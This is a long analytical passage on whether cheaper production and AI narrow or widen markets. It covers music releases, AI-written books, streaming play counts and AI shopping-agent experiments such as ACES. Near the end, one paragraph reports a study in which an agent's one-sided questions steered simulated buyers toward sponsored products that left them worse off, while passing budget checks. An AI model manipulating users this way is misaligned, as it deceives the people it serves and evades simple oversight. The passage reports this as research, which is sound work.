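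Anderson's long tail resembles the first case, since it concerns extra shelf space for products that already exist. Aguiar and Waldfogel call the second case the long tail in production. New music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, so to compare the two cases they asked what American listeners would lose if only a third of recent songs existed. They estimated demand from digital track sales in 17 countries, using a model in which songs compete more closely with each other than with other uses of money. They then predicted each new song's appeal from facts such as its genre, record label and the artist's earlier sales.

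Removing the two thirds of songs with the lowest predicted appeal harmed listeners nearly 20 times as much as removing the two thirds that sold worst. When revenue and production costs were also counted, the overall loss was still more than ten times as large.

The ratio barely changes with different assumptions about demand, but it depends heavily on how well labels can predict success. Talent scouts hear the song and meet the band, so they have information that a formula based on genre and past sales leaves out. If scouts forecast better than the formula, the true ratio is lower.

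Listeners also have to find the unexpected hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite earlier findings that new artists and independent labels account for a growing share of bestsellers, which suggests that listeners find at least some of them. A recommender with a severe cold-start problem would leave many of the additional releases undiscovered.

The study is less informative about whether musicians can make a living. It infers the cost of releasing a song from the expected revenue of the least promising release, so it assumes that every release is expected to at least break even. Worldwide revenue from recorded music had fallen by 70% since 1999. Because there were also more releases, the average one must have earned much less, and musicians needed lower costs or other income to carry on. American concerts took in $4.35 billion in 2011, compared with about $7 billion for recordings.

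Film-makers also gained cheaper production and digital distribution. *Changing the channel* (Benner and Waldfogel, 2023) examines whether these changes led them to make different films. It finds growth in both intended blockbusters and "middle tail" films, which are made for smaller audiences. The middle of the market therefore does not necessarily empty out when distribution moves online, contrary to what the long-tail debate sometimes assumed. However, making more films of one kind does not mean that they earn back their budgets.

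### Three times as many books

Language models have cut the cost of writing a book more sharply than digital recording cut the cost of making an album. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. Average use of new books fell, but the number of books with a modest readership rose.

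An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (May 2026), describes the method. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 e-books through the AI detector Pangram. They also estimated the AI share without a detector, by assuming that AI accounted for every release above the 2022 level. If releases triple, this second method gives an AI share of two thirds. The detector's figure passed 60% during 2025. The agreement is reassuring because *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

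Reimers and Waldfogel measured use by counting readers' ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer adjusted ratings than other books from the same month and category. Average use can fall while more books find readers. For example, if the number of new books rises from 1,000 to 3,000 and the share that find a readership falls from 10% to 5%, the number with a readership still rises from 100 to 150. The gain came from the middle of the market, since the best 200 books in each category and month attracted no more use than before.

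Versions of the paper give very different estimates of how much readers gained. The January 2026 version put the long-run gain at a quarter to a half of the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. NBER, the paper's publisher, put it at roughly 5% to 10% in a summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). The May version compared each year's releases with and without the AI books and found gains of 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The latest abstract describes the gain only as modest. These calculations do not all measure the same thing, but the January figure is out of date.

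The number of new releases rose sharply in music after 1999 and in books after 2022. The extra books tended to be worse, though, partly because of who used AI. In eight narrow categories that Reimers and Waldfogel examined in full, AI text appeared in more than 40% of new books by authors who first published after 2022, compared with about 10% for returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones used AI more. These differences between authors account for most of the gap in reader use between books with and without AI text. A smaller gap remains between books by the same author, although it shrank between 2023 and 2025.

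Authors who had published before language models arrived released more books afterward, and their output without AI held steady. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude in the May version that AI had not displaced these authors.

### Did human authors earn less?

An author can keep publishing while earning less from each book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined revenue using daily sales of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. It used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check the full text of every book. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of revenue around their launch. Their share of current sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

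Over three years, quarterly revenue rose to 8.9 times its starting level and the number of books selling at least one copy per quarter rose to 19.2 times, so revenue per selling book fell by 54%. This fall is not strong evidence of harm, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and therefore grew from almost none.

Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. Total revenue is $100,000 in the first quarter. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn $340,000. The number of selling books has grown 13-fold, but revenue has grown only 3.4-fold, so average revenue per book has fallen from $1,000 to $262, even though each new book earns as much as the first ones did. Some of the 54% fall probably comes from older books accumulating in this way.

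A second comparison avoids the problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven, so the weak sales of AI books cannot fully explain the decline. In the eighth, which groups fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. AI had spread latest and least in that group.

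Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that books without AI text held about 88% of the top sales ranks in their sample where AI text was rarest, and 63% where it was most common. This is weaker evidence, because we would expect a larger group of books to hold more of the top ranks.

These results are associations, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge, and they cover only eight genres. The mix of authors may also have changed between the 2023 and 2025 books. If some successful writers began using AI, their books would leave the no-AI group, and that group's average earnings would fall even if no individual earned less.

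Both studies find that AI books sell worse on average, that a few sell well and that AI books are catching up. Their findings on human authors differ partly because they measure different things. Reimers and Waldfogel count releases and ratings in 30 categories of e-book, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measure revenue in self-published fiction. The average price rose in the fiction sample, where revenue grew 8.9-fold and the number of copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so falling prices probably don't explain how human authors could have stable readership but lower revenue.

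Both studies could be describing the same author. Someone who used to release two novels a year, earning $10,000 from each, might now release three and earn $7,000 from each. The first study would count this author as more productive, and the second would record a 30% fall in revenue per book. The author's annual income would have risen from $20,000 to $21,000, for 50% more work. Neither study compares each author's total income before and after AI, or counts the authors who quit because they earned too little.

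AI has also created some high earners. Eight books with substantial AI text, all published under one author name, brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut. Other authors might otherwise have made these sales, though some of the buyers might have bought nothing.

Displacement is clearer with images. Samuel Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that, on a large marketplace for images, AI images crowded out the production of non-AI images while quality and variety rose. A buyer who needs a picture of a handshake may care little about who made it, whereas readers often follow a favourite novelist.

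### Songs with almost no listeners

Putting a song on a streaming service costs very little, so the number of songs available is a poor guide to how many musicians have an audience. Radio Facts gives play counts from the *2025 Year End Music Report* (2026) by Luminate, a company that tracks music sales and streams. The last column shows the most plays each group of songs could have had.

| Plays in 2025 | Number of tracks | Maximum total plays |
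| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | 120.5 million | 1.2 billion |
| 11 to 100 | 62.6 million | 6.3 billion |
| 101 to 1,000 | 40.7 million | 40.7 billion |
| More than 1,000 | About 29 million | Almost all the rest |

Tracks were played 5.1 trillion times in total, so the first three groups, which contain 88% of all tracks, had less than 1% of plays. Most of the newcomers are independent. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*, the major music companies distributed 3.8% of new tracks in 2025, down from 8% the year before.

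Payments are more concentrated than plays when a service requires a minimum number of plays. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. Luminate counts plays across many services, so almost all of the tracks in the first three groups would fall below that threshold on Spotify alone. Without the rule, each would have earned a few dollars at most. That money now goes to tracks above the threshold.

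The rule applies to each track separately, so a musician with 50 songs that each get 900 plays receives nothing for those 45,000 plays. A musician with one song that gets 45,000 plays receives royalties on all of them, though not enough to live on. Luminate's table also counts tracks, so it cannot show how many musicians earn a living, since one person may have a single track or several hundred.

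AI is adding to the number of unheard songs. In April 2026, Deezer (2026) reported that it was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 44% of all uploads. By July, they made up more than half of uploads, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026), and RTL reported 90,000 a day in *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026).

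Listening has changed much less. Deezer put AI tracks at 1% to 3% of plays in April, and said that 85% of those plays were fraudulent. On these figures, genuine plays of AI tracks were about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. A fraudster can upload songs and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties, which Deezer withholds when it detects the fraud.

The low share is partly a result of Deezer's own policy. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announced that Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations by October. If a service recommended these tracks freely, people might listen to them far more, and human musicians might lose more income. Deezer's policy shows how much control an intermediary has over entry, since anyone can still upload an AI song but few people will come across it.

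Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but according to Deezer's data, 57% of people had some. In the same survey, 69% of people thought such music threatened artists' livelihoods. A listener with only one AI song counts toward the 57%, so the figure could reflect very few plays and does not show that musicians have lost much income so far.

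### When a bookshop closes

Producers can also lose sales because a place to buy their products disappears. Götz, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *The Substitutability between Brick-and-Mortar Stores and e-Commerce*, estimated that the falling number of bookshops explains between 26% and 55% of the decline in German book sales from 2014 to 2017. Evidently, many customers did not switch to a website when bookshops closed, so people bought fewer books overall.

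Götz and colleagues found that when a bookshop closed, sales of fiction fell more than twice as much as sales of non-fiction. They suggest that advice, atmosphere and the way a shop presents its books may matter to some customers. Someone who needs a guide to tax law can search for it by title, but someone who wants a good novel may not know what to search for. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate covers a wide range and falling sales also cause shops to close.

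A study of market shares could easily miss this loss. Suppose a bookshop chain sells 60 copies of a bestseller and 20 of a less popular novel, while a website sells 50 of each. The chain closes and none of its customers go online. The less popular novel's share of the market rises from 39% to 50%, but its sales fall from 70 copies to 50. The market looks more varied because the chain's customers, who mostly bought the bestseller, have left it, but both authors are worse off.

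### More titles and fewer livelihoods

The number of titles on sale, the number that sell and the number of people who can make a living from them can change independently. In a hypothetical genre, readers spend $1 million a year and an author needs $30,000 a year to write full time. Twenty authors earn $40,000 each, and another 80 write in their spare time and earn $2,500 each. Each author has one book on sale.

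Newcomers then use AI to add 400 books, half of which sell at least one copy. Readers like the extra choice and spend $1.2 million. The newcomers earn $500,000 of this, and two of them earn $100,000 each. The spare-time authors earn the same as before, which leaves $500,000 for the original 20, or $25,000 each.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books on sale | 100 | 500 |
| Books that sell | 100 | 300 |
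| Readers' spending | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Authors earning at least $30,000 | 20 | 2 |

The original 20 might take part-time jobs and keep publishing. A count of releases would then show no displacement, even though 20 people had lost a full-time living. The catalogue can also shrink without changing plays or musicians' incomes. For example, Belfiore reports that Deezer plans to delete tracks that nobody has played for several months.

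Costs matter as much as revenue. Suppose each author spends $10,000 of their $30,000 on editing, covers and translation, and AI tools cut that to $4,000. An author then needs only $24,000, so the original 20 can continue on $25,000 each, and the number making a living rises from 20 to 22. Sales figures are the same whether or not costs fall. Chakrabarty and colleagues have unusually detailed revenue data, but we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth without data on authors' costs.

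## Controlled tests of AI shopping agents

An AI shopping agent can make purchases itself, so researchers can send one to the same mock shop thousands of times, change one detail and count what it buys. These tests measure demand, not survival, because sellers in a mock shop don't go out of business. But they show how sales might divide if many people let the same few models choose for them.

### Eight products in a mock shop

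Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a simulated shop called ACES. It has eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, each with eight products copied from Amazon listings. The agent opens the shop, takes a screenshot of the products, which are displayed in two rows of four, and puts one in the basket. The researchers tell it that the customer has no particular requirements and ask it to judge what would work well for "a typical person".

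To measure market shares, Allouah and colleagues ran each category 1,000 times per model, changing only the products' positions, which they shuffled each time. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness watch, in 45% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in only about 25%. Even if Claude had spread its other purchases evenly over the remaining seven watches, the HHI would have been about 0.25, the same as in a market with four equally popular products. The staplers from Arrow and Amazon Basics had no sales in 1,000 runs, which suggests a true rate below about 0.3%.

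Differences between models preserve some variety. If a third of buyers used each model, the Fitbit Inspire would have about 32% of the market instead of 45%.

Shuffling the products may also lead ACES to understate how concentrated sales would be on a site with a fixed ranking. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The published estimates imply that, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would buy the one in the top left corner 37% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude and 13% for Gemini. With shuffling, each product would appear in every position equally often, so all eight would sell equally, for an HHI of 0.125. If every agent saw the same page, GPT-4.1's purchases would have an HHI of about 0.21.

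These models are now more than a year old, and Allouah and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning because it makes an agent slower. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, presents results from the same simulator for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again report that models choose differently and that sales could concentrate on a few sellers. Newer models have since surpassed these three as well.

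### What makes an agent pick a product

To find out what affects the agent's choices, Allouah and colleagues created 500 versions of each category's page. They randomly altered prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how buyers choose. It gives each product *j* a score *U*<sub>j</sub>, the sum of the effects of its price, rating, number of reviews, badges and position, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is exp(*U*<sub>j</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products.

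For example, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score with Claude, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. This would raise a product's chance of being bought from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9). The table shows how other changes would affect the same product.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
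| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The effect of reviews puts new products at a disadvantage. The estimates imply that Claude would buy a product 2.6 times as often as an otherwise identical one with a tenth as many reviews. The ratio is 3.2 for Gemini and 5.5 for GPT-4.1. Extra purchases bring extra reviews, so an agent could reproduce the feedback loop behind popularity bias without seeing the shop's sales data. However, a large number of reviews is also evidence that a rating is reliable, and a careful human shopper would give it some weight too.

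*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human shoppers, which ACES does not. The researchers built ABxLab, a system that alters a web page before the agent reads it. In more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, they varied prices, ratings, product order and persuasive messages, such as claims that an item was popular or scarce. Agents responded far more strongly than people did to all of these.

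Strong responses to small differences in ratings can concentrate sales even when everyone agrees on which product is better. Suppose a slightly higher rating leads 55% of people, but 90% of agents, to choose one of two products. If agents replaced people as the buyers, the other product's share would fall from 45% to 10%, and the HHI would rise from 0.505 to 0.82. The agents would not necessarily be making a mistake, since a buyer who sees no other difference should choose the better-rated product every time.

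### Writing for the agent

A seller can respond by changing its listing. In another ACES experiment, the researchers chose one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite its title, using only the product's real features. The rewritten product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

The effect varied widely around the averages. The new title made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the rest the difference could be very large. After its title put "large", "non-slip" and "waterproof" near the front, one desk pad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer and 5 points with Claude.

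A better title costs almost nothing, so small sellers could benefit as easily as large ones. But Allouah and colleagues chose only among products that already had some sales, so the experiment cannot show whether a new title would have rescued the Arrow stapler. They also let only one seller per category rewrite its title. Sellers cannot all gain share by rewriting their titles, because shares add up to 100%.

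*Toolflation* (2026) uses newer models and lets every seller take part. It puts ten AI sellers in a market for software tools, with buyers that run on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that seller agents distort the market by tailoring their descriptions to AI buyers without being told to. Software tools are not consumer goods, but descriptions matter in both markets.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured how much a single sentence in a listing is worth. They showed models two products that matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

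When prices were equal, six of these cues looked equally strong, with models choosing the product with the cue at least 95% of the time. In the price test, the weakest of the six was worth 1.6% of the price and the strongest 21.4%. With the strongest cue, a seller of $100 headphones could charge up to about $121 and still win half of the choices. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but only with headphones and coffee machines, and they tested the full set of cues only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

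A cue's effect on variety depends on which sellers can honestly use it. Sellers of almost any good product can say "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", but only sellers of a popular one can claim more than 100,000 customers. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. Most cues had little effect on its choices, but the strongest claims of popularity still influenced them.

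### Familiar names

A model also picks up associations with brands and shops from its training data. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 mostly small models equivalent products labelled with different shop names, and the label alone changed which product they chose. Best Buy, an American electronics chain, won 97% of its comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries.

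Preferring an electronics specialist for electronics is sensible, and preferences among shops were weaker than among news outlets. But a shop that opened after the model was trained, or that few people have written about online, is at a disadvantage because it has no reputation for the model to draw on. This is another kind of cold start, and the shop cannot fix it by improving its products.

ACES found that models had different favourites, which might suggest that a seller ignored by one could rely on another. But Khan and colleagues found that where models had strong preferences among sources, they tended to rank the sources similarly, perhaps because companies train them on much of the same text. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents also favour some sources when they search for items themselves, and examines ways to reduce this preference.

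Telling a model to be neutral does not work well. When Khan and colleagues tested how models choose among Amazon sellers, prompts could push the models towards particular sellers, but instructions to disregard the source had little effect. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position, but products in the top row kept their advantage. The advantage also persisted when agents read a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot.

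### When the model changes

During the ACES research, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same products and prices, and a different product became the best seller among both office lamps and toilet papers. The Fitbit Versa fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore washing machine lost 26. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release favoured those in the top row.

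Such an update acts as a demand shock for sellers, suddenly changing their sales for reasons unrelated to their products or rivals. Replacing one model with another seems to be the main cause. The same versions of Claude and GPT-4.1 behaved almost identically when the researchers retested them about seven weeks apart.

Measures of concentration can miss this kind of risk. Suppose agents buy 10,000 lamps a year and a lamp maker needs 1,500 sales a year to survive. One version of a model gives maker A 30% of sales and maker B 5%, and the version that replaces it a year later reverses these shares. The HHI is the same in both years, and each maker would average 1,750 sales a year, enough to survive. But B sells only 500 lamps in the first year and may close before the update raises its sales.

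A large firm can borrow or rely on income from other products until the next update, but a small firm may not be able to. Sellers would also be safer if buyers used several models that changed at different times.

### How different people send the same order

The instructions in ACES suggest a more basic reason agents could narrow a market. People who want different things may all ask for "a good fitness watch". Unlike a recommender, which has each customer's history, the agent then has no way to tell them apart, so it looks for something that would suit a typical person and gives them all the same answer.

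*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) argues that agents' demand may be more uniform than people's because language models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data. It suggests that variety could come from differences between models, more randomness in a model's answers, or information about each user. Of these three, only information about the user matches products to the people who want them.

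Suppose 1,000 people want a fitness watch. An everyday watch is best for 400 of them, a watch with a long battery life for 250, a swimming watch for 200 and a running watch for 150. Assume that everyone would find the right one if they chose for themselves.

| How people buy | Everyday | Battery | Swimming | Running | HHI | People with the right watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
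| They choose for themselves | 400 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 0.29 | 1,000 |
| Half tell the agent what they need | 700 | 125 | 100 | 75 | 0.52 | 700 |
| Nobody does, and all use one model | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 400 |
| Nobody does, and half use a model that favours the battery watch | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 325 |
| Nobody does, and the agent picks at random | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.25 | 250 |

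Using two models instead of one halves the HHI, but fewer people get the right watch. Random choice gives the lowest HHI and the worst matches. It would keep a niche maker in business, though mainly by selling its watches to people who would have preferred something else. If the maker of the running watch needs 100 sales, it fails when only half of buyers describe their needs, even though every runner who mentions running gets the right watch.

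Real agents' choices vary more than the one-model row assumes, as the Fitbit Inspire's 45% share shows. People are also less expert than the first row assumes, and many would have bought the bestseller anyway. ACES cannot show how much agents narrow a market, because it has no data on what a comparable group of people would have bought from the same page.

The small assortment is another limitation. ACES shows the agent every product and gives each an equal chance of the best position. In a shop with thousands of watches, the agent may never see most of them. When someone asks a chatbot an open question, the model may have to generate the options itself. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls the resulting list a generated set and notes that its contents can vary when someone repeats the question. A brand missing from the list cannot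 be chosen for its price or ratings.

### Do instructions and memory bring variety back?

AI shopping agents follow clear instructions well. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a pink stapler, a particular brand or a product under a certain price, the newer models almost always bought the right one. Cherep and colleagues found that agents treated a user's preferences almost as hard rules. An obscure product can therefore sell through an agent if the people who want it say what they are looking for.

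Instructions to shopping agents add variety only if people give different ones. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 became nearly six times as sensitive to price. If two products were identical except that one was 10% cheaper, it would have bought the cheaper one about 1.2 times as often as the other without the instruction, and about 2.7 times as often with it. If most people ask for good value, the cheapest acceptable product could take most of the market.

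People also struggle to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports a paid experiment that gave each participant two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, one with the participant's own instructions and the other with a record of their past choices. Instructions written by an AI predicted participants' choices substantially better than their own instructions did, and about as well as the record of past choices. This suggests that an agent with access to a user's purchase history could serve unusual tastes the user would never think to mention.

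Current agents do not always use such information well. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a test of personalised web agents, six models correctly inferred the user's preference in 22.5% to 29.8% of cases and completed 10.4% to 15.6% of the tasks. The six included small models such as GPT-5-mini, so the leading agents of late 2026 may do better.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on users' preferences about how an agent helps them, not their taste in products. Systems that searched through stored memories did no better than no memory. Keeping notes in files worked better, but agents applied preferences in situations where those preferences did not fit. Even with the right preference in memory, models often returned to their default behaviour. If shopping agents do the same, they may buy the usual product even when they have someone's unusual tastes in memory.

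Researchers can also give a model a description of a customer and ask it to act as that person. In *MatrAIx* (2026), about 1,000 simulated customers chose between free and paid plans for Notion, a note-taking service. With GPT-5.5, 76% chose a paid plan, compared with 23% of the same customers with Claude Opus 4.8 and 94% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These models are much newer than those in ACES and had detailed information about each customer, but the choice of model still greatly affected demand. Reusens and colleagues also cite evidence that models are worst at following uncommon preferences, which niche sellers depend on.

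Better data about customers helps simulated shoppers behave more like real ones. *SimGym* (2026) compared the two at 20 online shops that had changed their design. Simulated shoppers based on a shop's own traffic data and generic ones each changed their behavior in the same direction as real customers at 15 of the 20 shops, but the data-based shoppers matched the size of the real response much better. These results concern average reactions to a website, and an agent could get those right while still buying everyone the same product.

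These tests mostly measure agents' single choices or average responses, so they don't show whether personalisation would spread sales over more products. Allouah and colleagues suggest comparing individuals with AI versions of themselves. Researchers could record what a thousand people buy, have agents shop for the same people with and without their histories, and compare each product's sales across the three cases.

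An agent could also ask shoppers what they want before it buys. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long trial in December 2025, Claude interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded their belongings on their behalf, with a budget of $100 per person. Each used item could sell only once, so the trial could not show whether agents would concentrate demand on a few products.

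The questions a shopping agent asks can steer a buyer as well as help one. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested an agent on 40 invented shopping cases, each with a sponsored product. The agent chose the sponsored product in 16 cases after a neutral question to the user and in 28 after a one-sided question. In all 12 additional cases, the user ended up with a worse product. Every purchase stayed within the user's budget, so a simple check that the agent had followed instructions would not have detected the problem. The users were simulated, and real shoppers might notice the slant.

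## AI assistants in actual use

In controlled tests, shopping agents choose a product and buy it. In actual use, most people who shop with an AI assistant ask it for advice and then make the purchase themselves. They can therefore still buy a product that the assistant leaves out, as they can with a recommender system.

### Many people ask, but few let the software buy

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday 2026, but that AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (0.016%). EMARKETER's *FAQ on AI shopping assistants* gives a December 2025 forecast that checkouts on AI platforms would make up 0.1% of US online retail sales in 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers orders around a single event and the second covers spending over a year. A purchase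 that a person makes inside a chatbot might also count only towards the second. On either figure, AI handles too few purchases to have made most markets noticeably more or less concentrated.

Many shoppers use AI to find deals but won't let it buy for them, according to a survey by the payments company ACI Worldwide described in *Consumers trust AI to advise, but don't consent to it purchasing* (Vartabedian, 2026). *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers also reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest.

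Asking for advice is much more common. EMARKETER reports that over 300 million Amazon customers used its assistant Rufus (now Alexa for Shopping) in 2025, and that about half of Walmart app users have tried its assistant, Sparky. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI services sent 91% more visits to US retail sites on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year earlier.

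Shoppers also use several assistants. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* puts shopping use at 40.9% for ChatGPT, 38.5% for Google's Gemini (up from 26% a year earlier), 13.5% for Rufus and 7.5% for Sparky. Since models in the ACES tests tended to pick different products, this spread should let more products survive than if everyone used one assistant.

### Randomised trials on a retail platform

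Amazon's chief executive has said that customers who use Rufus are about 60% more likely to complete a purchase. That does not show that Rufus causes the extra purchases, because people who are about to buy have more reason to ask questions. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven such trials, five of which measured sales, that a large cross-border retail platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024.

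| What the AI did | What the control group got | Change in sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | A basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | The existing text, if there was any | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing messages | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
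| Rewrote titles for Google adverts | The original titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

The chatbot's effect is large partly because the control group got no help. Shoppers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who had only human staff, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

Early versions of the paper stressed that small and new sellers gained more, but the June 2026 version no longer firmly supports this. The estimated gains are often larger for these sellers, but most of the differences are not statistically significant. The same is true of products in less concentrated categories and products that sell less. The clear difference that remains is that people who had bought little on the platform gained more than experienced customers.

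The trials were also not well suited to finding an effect on small sellers. The chatbot and the product descriptions covered only goods that the platform sold itself, so two of the three trials with significant sales gains provide no evidence about independent sellers. In the other trials, Fang and colleagues classed sellers as small if they were in the group that made up the bottom half of total sales. That group could include fairly successful businesses, so its average could easily hide an effect on the smallest sellers.

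The best sign that AI assistants help overlooked products is that sales rose by 6.5% for products with no description or one under 50 words, but did not rise significantly for products with longer descriptions. However, a product with a short or missing description is not necessarily obscure.

Even a real gain of 2.9% might not lift a struggling seller above its viability threshold. The trials also reached only a small fraction of the platform's shoppers, so they cannot show what happens when every seller has the same tools and competes for the same customers. (One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others were consultants to it.)

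### What people do after a recommendation

Fang and colleagues' study cannot show which products the chatbot recommended, because the platform withheld the conversations for confidentiality and privacy reasons. Two studies from Scrunch AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, track individual recommendations beyond the conversation. The first, *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), used a panel of people who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

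Many mentions of a brand involve something the person already uses, such as a question about a Netflix download, so it would be a mistake to count later visits to Netflix as an effect of the mention. Iannelli and Ai therefore focused on recommendations to people who had not recently searched for the brand, visited its site or looked at its products at a retailer. They compared each person's behaviour in the week after the recommendation with their behaviour two, three and four weeks earlier.

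| What the person did within a week | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point |

People might have been shopping more that week, so Iannelli and Ai also looked at competing brands that the same answers did not name. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points, so a general interest in, say, running watches is an unlikely explanation. An interest in one particular brand could still have led to both the conversation and the search.

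Anderson's long-tail argument suggests that recommendations should matter most for brands people would not otherwise have thought of. Iannelli and Ai tested this using visits to each brand's Wikipedia page as a measure of fame, and found no reliable difference between better-known and lesser-known brands. However, they had chosen widely recognised brands, so the test cannot show what a recommendation does for a brand that hardly anyone has heard of.

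Even if each recommendation brought every brand the same number of extra visitors, it would matter more to a small brand. A thousand recommendations would bring roughly ten extra people to a retailer's page, which is a large increase for a brand that usually gets 20 visitors a week and a trivial one for a brand that gets 20,000. The small brand benefits only if the assistant recommends it, so the main question is how assistants distribute their recommendations.

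A brand's position in the answer mattered little. Across all mentions, searches rose by 2.1 points for the first brand in an answer, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for later brands. If that holds more widely, an assistant that lists three brands spreads attention more evenly than a ranked list of search results or songs, where the top few get most of it.

The second study, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), tracked visits to twenty large retailers between July and October 2026. When an answer named a product at a store the person had not visited in the past week, the chance that they viewed that product there within a day rose from 0.02% to 2.07%. On days when people went to the store and opened product pages, 44% of the time they viewed a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% for a product from a similar answer given to someone else.

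Of these shoppers' visits that followed a recommendation, 89% showed no sign of a click on a link in the answer, and more than half came after a web search. Sales records that rely on links therefore understate assistants' influence. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* examined 973 online shops from August 2024 to July 2025 and found just over 50,000 transactions that came through ChatGPT, about 0.03% of the 164 million from other channels. Iannelli and Ai estimate that links capture about one in five of the extra visits that answers bring. Multiplying the ChatGPT transactions by five would give 0.15%, still a very small share, though the use of AI for shopping has grown quickly since then.

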